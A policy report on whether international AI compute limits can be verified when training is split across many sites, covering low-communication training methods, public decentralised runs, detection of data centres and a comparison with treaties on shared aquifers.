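# International agreements on distributed AI training compute that is hard to observe

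## How AI training is split across sites, and why that makes it hard to see

Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, or require states to declare their largest training projects and open them to inspection. Most of these proposals depend on large training projects being hard to hide, because training a leading model takes a great many specialised chips, which developers keep in a small number of enormous buildings.

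In distributed training, a developer trains one model on chips at several separate sites. Companies adopted it for commercial reasons, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. But it also means that the computing used to train a model, which an agreement would limit, may not be concentrated at one conspicuous site.

### What a training run is, and how to measure one

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that a computer combines with an input to produce an output. Training sets those numbers. The chips process a batch of text, compare the model's predictions with the text that comes next, and calculate the gradient, which shows which way a small change to each parameter would improve the predictions. They adjust the parameters accordingly, then repeat the process with the next batch.

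The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it takes, counted in FLOP. The standard approximation is C = 6ND, where C is the size of the run, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter per token, and computing the gradient takes another four. INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, therefore took about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

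Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One unit is the speed of one NVIDIA H100 chip, about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to its public database of AI data centres, bases the unit on 8-bit operations instead, which an H100 performs twice as fast. An H100 counts as one unit under either definition, but a chip whose 8-bit speed is more than twice its 16-bit speed counts for more under Epoch AI's.

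*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (The model uses only some of its parameters on any one token, and N in the formula counts only those.) A single H100 at full speed would need more than a century to do this much computation, while ten thousand of them at 30 per cent of full speed would need about thirteen days.

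### Why developers prefer one large site

Ten thousand chips can split a batch of training data, but with ordinary methods they have to pool their gradients after every batch. Expensive hardware sits idle until the exchange finishes, so developers group chips into clusters, with connections fast enough for the chips to work on one task.

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes how the company designed its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta to reduce the time chips spend exchanging data. Each rack holds up to 72 chips. Beyond the rack, chips communicate at 800 gigabits per second, about 13,000 times the upload speed of a typical home internet connection. Microsoft put the racks on two storeys to shorten the cables.

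Practical concerns also lead developers to build large sites when nothing pushes them to spread out. Rahman points out that one maintenance crew can look after all the hardware, and that chips that share memory recover more easily when one of them breaks. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* adds that every long-distance link is another point of failure, that each new site brings its own permits and labour market, and that some future training method might need more communication than scattered sites could support.

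### What gives a large site away

The largest site by power in Epoch AI's database, an Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 1,037 megawatts. Practically all of that electricity becomes heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is too bulky to fit indoors. Analysts who work from satellite images look first for this equipment, which appears as rows of box-shaped units with fans on top, on the roof or along the walls. They also look for neat lines of diesel backup generators beside the building and a substation where the grid connection comes in. Warehouses are the buildings most often confused with data centres. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a building of similar size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

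Large sites also leave records. In the United States, backup generators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often gives their number and capacity and sometimes includes blueprints. Companies publicize their projects, and very few suppliers sell chips in these quantities. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that ownership data link 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company, although knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is.

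Using mostly public sources, Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. That is a good result for a private research group, and a state with its own satellites and intelligence services should be able to cover more. But most of the sites it lists are American, and sites under 100 megawatts can be missed and may together hold a significant amount of computing power.

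### Training with few exchanges

Small sites matter much more if they can train a model together, which until recently they could not do over the ordinary internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model like DeepSeek-V3, which took about 235,000 updates to train. To synchronise once, each site must send and receive a 32-bit number for each of 671 billion parameters. This would take about eight days over a home connection, which typically uploads at 60 megabits per second. If the sites synchronised after every update, the run would last about 5,000 years, nearly all of it spent waiting for data.

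The way round this is to synchronise less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind whose title is short for "distributed low-communication", set out the method on which most later work builds:

1. Every site receives the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, H. In the main experiment H was 500.
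3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference sums up everything that the 500 steps changed.
4. The sites send in these differences, and a coordinating program averages them.
5. The program applies the average to the shared model, keeping some momentum from earlier rounds, and sends the result back to every site for the next round.

With k sites, the average is Δ = (1/k) Σ (θ − θᵢ), where θ stands for the parameters at the start of the round and θᵢ for those of site i at the end. The sites communicate once every H steps, so traffic falls by a factor of H.

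In the experiment by Douillard and colleagues, averaging eight copies of a model produced a good one, even though the copies drifted in different directions while training apart for 500 steps at a time. The model, which had 150 million parameters, reached a perplexity (a score for prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.02, against 15.30 for conventional training that used the same data and computing but synchronised at every step. Lengthening the gap between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent. However, the largest model tested had 400 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3.

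Even if synchronising only every 500 steps also worked for the larger model, the 5,000 years would fall to ten, which is still far too long. So developers also shrink each message. They can round every number from 32 bits to 4, which makes the message eight times smaller and would cut the ten years to a little over one. They can also send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round. A variant named Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and synchronises them in turn while the chips keep working, so the data flow steadily and much of the waiting disappears. With these methods, a home connection would no longer rule out the run, though it would still be a poor way to train a model.

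The savings come with a loss of model quality that grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates from later experiments that going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Naively extending the trend to 10,000 sites implies about six times as much FLOP as a centralised run of equal quality. This helps those drafting an agreement somewhat, because a developer who spreads a run across many sites needs more chips, which can be counted in a registry.

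In DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, all the sites move in step, so one slow or broken site delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, describes the newest version, which lets each site run at its own pace. A central program waits only until a minimum number of sites have sent their results, then merges them, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text. Slower sites catch up later. Douillard (2026) reports that in a simulation of eight data centres the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centres can often get without laying new cable. In separate tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, average benchmark accuracy was 64.1 per cent, against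 64.4 for conventional training. The method's tolerance of failure may matter as much for enforcement as its low bandwidth, because training continues when a whole site drops out and would presumably also continue if inspectors closed one.

All these methods require each site to hold the entire model. Pipeline parallelism instead gives each site only some of the model's layers. Each site does its part of the calculation and passes the intermediate results to the next. As a model grows, the computation it needs grows faster than the data passed between layers, so slow links slow the training of a large model less than that of a small one.

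### Three situations that share a name

People use "distributed" and "decentralised" almost interchangeably, which confuses policy debate. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates the terms by classifying training runs according to how many parties contribute chips and how many places the chips are in. xAI's Grok 3 used one party's chips in one place. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used one party's chips in several places, which the paper calls distributed training. INTELLECT-1 used many parties' chips in many places, which the paper calls decentralised training. There is no known example of a run that used many parties' chips in one place. Older usage still causes confusion because, for example, Epoch AI's essay on the power problem has "decentralized" in its title but is about a single company with many sites.

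The grid is useful, but an agreement also needs to distinguish developers who want to avoid notice from those who don't. The grid puts a company that issues press releases about its new fibre link in the same box as an actor who is hiding small sites from inspectors.

GeekWire reports that Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites, roughly 700 miles apart, are joined into a single system by a fibre network. Companies link sites because the biggest clusters are outgrowing the power, cooling and floor space of any one facility, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. Companies with such networks have little need for DiLoCo, a training method that lets sites synchronise less often. Epoch AI sketched a ten-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The sites would synchronise after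 every batch, as in ordinary training, and each exchange would take less than a quarter of a second. The network would cost about $410 million and add less than one per cent to the cost of building the data centres.

An outside observer can photograph every site, because each one is large, and can read about the cables in the news. *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* (Casper, 2026) reports plans for more than 8,000 miles of new long-distance fibre, with Nvidia as an early customer. But the observer can't see which jobs run on one site, which run on several, or whom they are run for.

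Volunteer networks are almost the reverse, because an observer can see the training run and its approximate size but may not know who owns the machines or where they are. Start-ups such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research pool machines from many independent owners and train models over the internet. They announce their runs and operate public platforms because attention brings contributors. Epoch AI was able to estimate that the largest network active in late 2025 had about 1/300 of the computing speed of a leading data centre.

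Some of these developers want networks with no central control. Kryś and colleagues describe peer-to-peer designs in which machines join without anyone's approval, check one another's work using cryptographic proofs and reorganise themselves when one fails. No training network had fully achieved this when they wrote in 2025. If one does, a government that wants to stop a training run may have no company it can order to stop it and no central server it can shut down.

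The remaining case is a hidden network, in which one actor spreads a training run across many small sites to keep each below the size that triggers registration. Rahman studied this case with a simulator and concluded that such a network could exceed the training limits in current proposals, although the result depends on extrapolating published experiments to larger scales. Each node (a self-contained group of chips in the run) leaves only weak traces in the form of chip purchases, electricity bills, staff and some network traffic. The actor might also rent chips and divide the run among several cloud providers to avoid oversight, which Kryś and colleagues call "compute structuring". Each provider would have only part of the evidence, so detection would probably require providers to share information about their customers, which they currently have little reason to do.

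Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating evidence about one of these situations as evidence about another. Microsoft's fibre does not show that anyone can train a leading model in secret. The modest size of volunteer networks is weak evidence of what an actor with a large budget could do, because the main limit on those networks is how many chips they can persuade people to lend.

### Finding, measuring and linking

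Verification is how one party to an agreement gains confidence that another is keeping it. With distributed training, inspectors have to find a site, measure what it computes, and determine whether it is working with other sites. Solving one of these problems does not solve the next.

How easily a site can be found depends mostly on its size, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe the physical signs at three scales. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that looks unusual on such a small building. At 1,000, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or hotel. At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, and millions of businesses use a similar amount of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical lower limit for satellite detection at around 10,000, but they acknowledge that this number rests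 on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

A site's computing power is hard to measure even when its location is known. Satellite images do not show chips, so analysts estimate the site's power use from its cooling equipment, guess the type of chip from what the owner is known to have bought, and calculate a computing speed from the two. Power alone is a poor guide to speed. In Epoch AI's figures, New Carlisle draws more electricity than Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis (1,037 megawatts against 946), yet Colossus 2 has about a third more computing power (1.1 million H100-equivalents against 818,000). Speed is also only a measure of capacity. The FLOP that went into a particular model depend on how long and how hard the chips worked on it, and on how much of their time went to inference (running finished models for users),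 none of which satellite images show.

Distributed training has made it harder to link sites to the same training run. When sites had to synchronise after every batch, the dedicated fibre between them was a clue that they were working together. Low-communication methods remove the need for that fibre. The contributors to INTELLECT-1 worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged data for seven minutes over the ordinary internet. Traffic on that scale could have many innocent explanations. Rahman warns that a regulator who has found a node may still be unable to prove that it belongs to a distributed run. Even after counting the chips and reading the electricity meter, an inspector might not know whether the site was a small firm's server room or a hundredth of a training run that the agreement forbids.

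## How large distributed training runs can become

An agreement that covers only large sites leaves out training spread across small ones, so its drafters need a rough estimate of how large such training runs can become. The best evidence comes from groups that have trained models over the ordinary internet and published the details. Their runs are still small, and researchers disagree about how fast such runs will grow and whether someone with far more chips could secretly carry out much larger ones.

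### What people have trained so far

Training Prime Intellect's 2024 model INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. At its peak, the run used 112 H100 chips in 14 groups, all from contributors the company had approved. The chips spent about 82 per cent of the time computing and the rest waiting for data.

The largest finished run on public record is about eight times bigger. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out at about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, with about 17 contributing to an average round. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join without approval, a requirement that excluded hobbyists with a gaming computer.

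The participants trained separately for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing about 94.5 per cent of the time. Although the model was seven times larger than INTELLECT-1, the pauses were much shorter, mainly because the software compressed each update more than 146-fold. The upload speed was at most 110 megabits per second, about twice that of a typical home connection.

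An open run must also guard against participants who submit junk or copy someone else's work to collect the reward. In each round, a program tested whether a sample of the updates improved the model's predictions. It penalised participants whose updates helped more with randomly chosen text than with the text they were supposed to train on. A single actor who owned all the machines could skip these checks.

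The resulting model is decent but dated. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the conventional way in 2023 on nearly twice as many tokens. The comparison somewhat favours the newer model, because training data and methods have changed since 2023. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes it as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

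A large amount of training compute does not guarantee a capable model. Lidin and colleagues tested Nous Research's Consilience 40B when its training had used about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly five times as much as INTELLECT-1. It scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, about what guessing would give.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Share of time computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 82% |
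| Consilience 40B (first run) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | – |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 94.5% |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | – |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 82% |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 5 × 10²¹ | – |

The developers of some later projects advertise that their models have more parameters than Covenant-72B, but parameter counts are a poor measure of a run's size without the number of tokens. Orion-100B, from the start-up Macrocosmos, has 100 billion parameters, but the company stopped training after two days because of the cost. The model had processed only 1.1 billion tokens by then, so the run took about one seven-hundredth of the computing that went into Covenant-72B. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls it a demonstration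 that the system works, which seems fair. The run used 48 chips in five American data centres, and each chip held only a slice of the model, so a participant could join with one chip at about $1.25 an hour. A machine fit for Covenant-72B rents for about $50 an hour. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration on four machines of an even larger model, with 176 billion parameters.

Pluralis-8B is more informative about ordinary people's computers. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report that 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, took part over 40 days. Training continued as machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63 per cent as much text as a conventional data-centre set-up. The software can evidently handle many participants, but a snapshot of Pluralis's public dashboard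 during the run shows the company itself supplying 92 per cent of the computing power. The company's next run, Pluralis-13B, was smaller, and Pluralis's *What is Agora?* describes it as a systems test.

Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that pays people for AI work. The team behind the model left the network in April 2026, and BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that the team's successors planned a model with a trillion parameters. There is no public sign that they have trained it. By August, they had released Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a model with 10 billion parameters produced by an open competition to improve a shared model.

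A run can also be small because it starts from a model someone else has already trained. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 began with QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and improved it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training favours the attempts that score well. Machines can generate attempts separately with little communication. More than 800 machines took part, and Epoch AI reports that generating attempts used four times as much computing as the training itself. Nous Research explains in *Introducing Hermes 4.3* that it also took an existing model, with 36 billion parameters, and did all its further training over the internet. Such a run may add only a small fraction of the total FLOP used to train the finished model.

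Google has the most impressive engineering results, though with its own hardware. Douillard reports that the 12-billion-parameter run with Decoupled DiLoCo was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with very frequent hardware failures, the system spent 88 per cent of its time on useful training, compared with 27 per cent for the conventional method. The team also mixed two generations of Google's chips in one run without losing quality, which would help anyone who had to build a network from whatever chips were available.

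### What each extra site costs

Time lost to communication is now a fairly minor expense. The loss of quality that comes with each extra site matters more.

Epoch AI's figures imply that training across eight sites takes 1.5 times as much FLOP as training an equally good model at a single site, and that training across 10,000 sites takes about six times as much. These figures come from assuming that each eightfold increase in the number of sites, N, multiplies the required FLOP by 1.5. The penalty is then 1.5 raised to the power log₈ N, or roughly N^0.2. For 10,000 sites, log₈ N is about 4.4, and 1.5 to the power 4.4 is about six. By the same rule, 20 sites would need about 1.8 times as much FLOP as a single site, and 1,000 sites nearly four times as much.

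Nobody has tested the rule anywhere near 1,000 sites. At small numbers of sites, the penalty is hard to see in published results. INTELLECT-1 scores about as well on Epoch AI's capability index as a conventional model trained with a similar amount of compute at around the same time. Cruz is more pessimistic about larger numbers, arguing that when every site holds the whole model, adding sites beyond a couple of dozen brings diminishing returns. Cruz is promoting a rival design that splits the model between sites, but this view is consistent with the direction of Epoch AI's estimate.

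Because of the penalty, a limit on FLOP is also stricter for a split run. If two developers both stay just under the limit, the one who splits the run among 1,000 sites gets a worse model than the one who uses a single data centre, and would have to far exceed the limit to match it.

### Whether small sites could catch up

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models of the time. The compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that used in frontier runs had been growing about 5-fold a year.

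If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20/5 = 4 every year, so a gap of size G would close in t = ln G / ln 4 years. A 1,000-fold gap would close in 5.0 years, at the end of 2030. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which would correspond to a starting gap of about 2,000-fold.

The gap may be smaller than that, depending on which models count as frontier. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Covenant-72B is about 200 times below 10²⁶ FLOP, a gap that would close in 3.8 years.

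On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that the disclosure was really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's most capable models may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic has better methods and data than a volunteer project, so it gets far more out of 10²⁶ FLOP, but that is less reassuring if the people running a hidden network used to work at a leading lab.

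For someone drafting an agreement, the relevant comparison is between decentralised runs and the treaty's compute limit rather than the frontier, because the frontier moves while the limit stays fixed until the parties change it. If decentralised runs grew 20-fold a year from 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, they would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about a year and 10²⁶ in less than two.

But this growth has not continued so far. At 20-fold a year, the largest run would have reached about 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026. Covenant-72B still holds the record, and it falls within the range that Epoch AI gave a year earlier. A trend based on a few projects will be uneven, and one well-funded run could restore it, but the 20-fold figure needs the caveat that the past year does not fit it.

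Epoch AI did not expect the trend to last either. It thinks that the technical problems are probably soluble, even at the scale of the largest models, and that the shortage will be of chips. It looked at two earlier networks to judge how much computing power people might pool:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. A network of that speed could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the size of the run behind GPT-4.
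- Bitcoin's network comprises about $30 billion worth of equipment. The machines are useless for AI, but the same money would buy a data centre of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

These two cases suggest that decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger than they were in late 2025. Epoch AI concludes that fast growth could last another three to six years, but this looks too long. At 20-fold a year, runs would grow by a factor of 50 in 1.3 years and by a factor of 5,000 in 2.8 years. Three to six years is about right for growth of 4-fold a year, which is the rate at which the gap with the frontier shrinks. The correction strengthens Epoch AI's main conclusion, because even a network as rich as Bitcoin's would reach its limit within three years. If frontier runs grew 5-fold a year, they would by then be nearly 100 times larger than in late 2025 and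 still about 20 times larger than the biggest decentralised runs.

Both comparisons are loose. Folding@home's volunteers had slower computers than the same number of people would have now. They were also unpaid, whereas participants in Covenant-72B earned rewards, as Bitcoin miners do. Bitcoin is probably the better guide to how large a paying network could become if the rewards were large enough, although very few such networks have come close to Bitcoin's size. Even the lower of the two ceilings, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is about 40 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

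Clark argues in *Import AI 439* that decentralised training matters politically, even though it will probably never match the frontier. Only about five companies can currently train a leading model, and pooling chips would let universities, governments and other groups build much larger models than they can now. A government that joined an agreement to limit training would have to decide whether it wants these groups to have that ability.

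### Whether a hidden run is a near threat

Folding@home and Bitcoin indicate how many chips people will lend to or invest in an open project, but they don't show what one determined actor would do with its own chips. For a single actor, Rahman's simulations suggest that training runs above the thresholds in existing and proposed rules are feasible on clusters too small to require registration, though at a cost that rises steeply with scale.

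The simulator's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies training in parallel. Rahman extrapolates to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Even Covenant-72B used about a hundredth of the compute that Rahman expects to be feasible. Rahman acknowledges that the exact numbers are very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP.

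How much arithmetic a set of chips can do is well understood, so it seems safe to conclude that a large enough network could exceed a limit on FLOP. How good the resulting model would be is much less clear. Rahman converts lost quality into lost FLOP with a formula that researchers fitted to conventional runs of up to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The error could go in either direction, so a run that exceeds the limit might produce a mediocre model or one that is better than the simulator predicts.

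The main argument against worrying about this soon is that few companies have enough chips. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told the news site Transformer in September 2025 that the fears were overstated. According to Transformer's article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply the computing for a frontier model, even across several locations. Governments can watch what those companies buy, and cloud providers know who rents large numbers of chips from them.

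The article adds that many small sites would need large amounts of new fibre, which would be easy to notice. That was reasonable in 2025, but Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, has since been trained without special cables. The argument about ownership has held up better, though it also has a weakness. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest belongs to large cloud companies, which a government could also watch, but there are many more cloud users than frontier labs.

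How reassuring this is depends on where an agreement sets its limit. With chips running at 30 per cent of full speed, a 100-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3,900 H100-equivalents, or 0.025 per cent of the world's stock, which Epoch AI put at about 15.7 million in December 2025. A run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP over the same period, roughly the size of the largest runs in Epoch AI's comparison, takes about 234,000, or 1.5 per cent. Sellers, power companies or a rival government would very likely notice anyone gathering that many chips. A few thousand could more plausibly go unnoticed, even if the developer needs several times more to make up for the quality lost by splitting the run.

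Mueller goes further than Rahman. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites his argument that AI computing is just distributed computing, so controlling it would mean controlling all the world's networked computers, which is unrealistic at best. The paper treats this as the strongest sceptical position and accepts that frontier runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. The public runs do not yet support that forecast, but they suggest that a low limit will become hard to enforce well before a high one. This is awkward because the people who worry most about AI tend to want a low limit.

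Gathering the chips would also be harder for a private company than for a state. Rahman thinks purchases on the necessary scale are easy to detect when private firms make them in a market economy. A government can buy chips through its own agencies or take them from companies on its territory, and it can order everyone involved to keep quiet.

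## Why shared rivers have many treaties and shared aquifers few

States have signed hundreds of agreements about shared rivers but only a handful about shared aquifers, which are bodies of underground water that lie beneath two or more states. One plausible reason is that groundwater is harder to see and measure than a river. If that is the reason, an agreement on AI training could run into the same trouble with training runs split across many small sites. But there are other plausible reasons, and it is hard to tell which of them explain the difference.

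### How large the gap is

More than 600 international agreements govern shared rivers and lakes. At most a few tens cover specific aquifers, and legal scholars usually count fewer. Eckstein (2021), in *International Law for Transboundary Aquifers*, counts five or six treaties and five informal arrangements.

Counts of aquifer agreements differ because people disagree about what to include. Only three of the best-known arrangements are full treaties. They cover the Genevese aquifer under France and Switzerland, the Guarani aquifer in South America and the Al-Disi aquifer under Jordan and Saudi Arabia. Eckstein also includes the arrangements for two huge aquifers under the Sahara, although these are based on ministerial declarations. A looser count includes memoranda between local bodies, such as the water utilities of El Paso in Texas and Ciudad Juárez in Mexico. River treaties now mention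 groundwater more often, usually as a side issue. The main UN treaty on shared rivers, the 1997 Watercourses Convention, covers groundwater only if it belongs to the same system as a river or lake and normally flows to the same end point, so it leaves out many aquifers.

About 42 per cent of international river basins have at least one dedicated agreement, compared with 1 to 2 per cent of transboundary aquifers. These shares are a fairer comparison than the number of treaties, because one river can have several.

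The number of shared aquifers is uncertain. Eckstein writes that there are twice as many shared aquifers as shared rivers and lakes, based on a total of about 600. According to Walton, a reporter for the water news site Circle of Blue, the 2009 edition of the standard world map showed 279 aquifers, drawn as plain circles. The 2015 edition showed 366 with proper outlines, plus 226 "groundwater bodies", a European Union administrative category. UN-Water, the UN's coordinating body for water, later gave a figure of 468. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives 426, against 313 shared rivers and lakes. By that count, aquifers outnumber rivers and lakes by a little over a third, rather than two to one, which hardly changes the contrast in treaties.

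The Statistics Division also reports that working arrangements cover an average of 59 per cent of countries' territory in shared basins. But this average combines rivers, lakes and aquifers, so it is weak evidence about aquifers alone.

### How poor measurement could prevent a treaty

Rivers give negotiators something definite to divide. The 1960 Indus Waters Treaty gives Pakistan most of the water from three western rivers and India the water from three eastern ones, and either country can see which river the other has dammed. The treaty is still not secure, although the two governments do not dispute where the rivers are. Arab News' *Pakistan hails UN backing for cross-border water cooperation amid India treaty dispute* reports that India put the treaty "in abeyance" after an attack in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025. A court of arbitration ruled in August 2026 that it remains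 in force, but India rejects the proceedings.

Countries can disagree first about whether an aquifer is shared at all. Dozens of countries pump from shared aquifers, and Eckstein writes that they often do not know the aquifer crosses a border. Even along the border between the United States and Mexico, estimates of the number of shared aquifers range from 8 to 36. Walton reports that Eckstein and colleagues reviewed the existing data and had reasonable confidence in 16, some confidence in another 8 and limited confidence in the remaining 12.

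The uncertainty arises because geologists learn most of what they know about aquifers from boreholes, which are usually less than half a metre wide and tens or hundreds of metres apart (Gander, *Factors Preventing Finalization of the Draft Articles in the 2008 UNGA Resolution*). Experts can interpret the same boreholes differently. When researchers from Arizona and the Mexican state of Sonora assessed two aquifers together, they first had to agree on which layers of rock counted as part of them.

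Once two states agree that they share an aquifer, they need to know how much each of them takes. The aquifer's yearly budget is roughly

ΔS = R − Q − P₁ − P₂

where ΔS is the change in the amount of water stored, R is the water that seeps in, Q is the water that drains away naturally, and P₁ and P₂ are the amounts that the two states pump. If the first state meters its own wells, it knows P₁. To work out P₂, it also needs the other three quantities, and it may have only a rough idea of any of them.

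Suppose the aquifer lost 10 million cubic metres of water last year and the first state pumped 20 million. If natural inflow exceeded natural outflow by 15 million, the neighbour pumped 5 million, but if the difference was 30 million, the neighbour pumped 20 million. Both estimates of the difference might be defensible, and one implies four times as much pumping by the neighbour as the other.

The first state may not know how much groundwater its own users pump either. Communities along the border between the United States and Mexico have pumped groundwater for decades, mostly without meters. In some countries, private owners hold many wells.

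Harm to an aquifer also takes a long time to appear. Groundwater moves between 0.01 and 10 metres a day, according to *Securing a Shared Hidden Resource* by Albrecht, Varady and colleagues. Pollution that travels with the water covers a kilometre in 100 days at the fastest speed and in about 270 years at the slowest. Water levels can fall sooner, but Walton reports that problems may still take a decade or more to show.

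In the Mekong Delta, where Cambodia and Vietnam share an aquifer, the harm from pumping is still mostly a forecast. Stanford University researchers calculated that if irrigated land in Cambodia kept growing by 10 per cent a year, watered mostly from wells, the aquifer in Vietnam would be drawn down, threatening the dry-season supplies of 1.5 million people who use shallow wells. One of the researchers acknowledged that the underground water there was still very poorly understood, which would make it hard for Vietnam to accuse Cambodia of causing harm.

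A government in this position can't work out a fair share because it doesn't know how much water there is. If it signed a treaty anyway, it could not prove that its neighbour was pumping too much, and an honest neighbour could not prove that it was keeping to the limit.

### Other explanations

This account is plausible, but so are several others. Gander lists about 30 obstacles to an international agreement on aquifers, and invisibility is only one of them.

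Sovereignty is probably one reason aquifers have fewer treaties, but it seems unlikely to account for most of the gap. Governments tend to regard whatever lies under their territory as their own, which makes more sense for rock than for water, which moves. This sense of ownership may depend partly on visibility, since it is easier to think of water as yours when you can't see it flow in from a neighbouring country. But states also have sovereignty over the riverbeds on their territory, and they often sign river treaties. Draft rules that a UN body completed in 2008 explicitly recognise each state's sovereignty over its part of an aquifer, and states have still not turned them into a treaty.

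A stronger rival explanation is timing, since people fought over rivers long before they had the pumps to empty an aquifer. Albrecht and colleagues report that groundwater extraction has grown by about 3 per cent a year over the past few decades, fast enough to double every 23 years. States signed the first treaty devoted to managing a shared aquifer only in the late 1970s, while the modern record of river treaties goes back to 1820. River law was slow to develop too. The UN adopted the Watercourses Convention 27 years after the idea first appeared in draft, and the convention took another 17 years to come into force. Groundwater law may be at an earlier stage. However, states have signed only a few more aquifer treaties in the nearly 50 years since the first, even though pumping has grown greatly in that time.

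There are also fewer open disputes over aquifers, so governments have less reason to negotiate. Eckstein describes quarrels over shared groundwater as minor compared with those over rivers, and Gander notes that no current conflict is pushing states to act. The shortage of disputes is hard to separate from poor visibility, because people rarely complain about harm they haven't noticed or can't trace to a neighbour.

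Weak institutions may also help explain why aquifer treaties are rare. Only about half of the world's countries have laws to preserve groundwater, and a government that doesn't control its own wells can hardly promise a neighbour anything about them. But many of the same governments have signed river treaties, so something particular to groundwater must also matter. Poor measurement is an obvious possibility.

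Another possible explanation is that some governments don't want their aquifers measured. A state that pumps more than its share has little to gain from a joint survey that might prove it. Gander lists this reluctance among the political obstacles, and Eckstein names China, Iraq and Uzbekistan as countries that closely guard information about their fresh water. If this is common, states fail to measure aquifers partly because they don't want to make commitments about them, and better instruments would help less than the visibility explanation implies.

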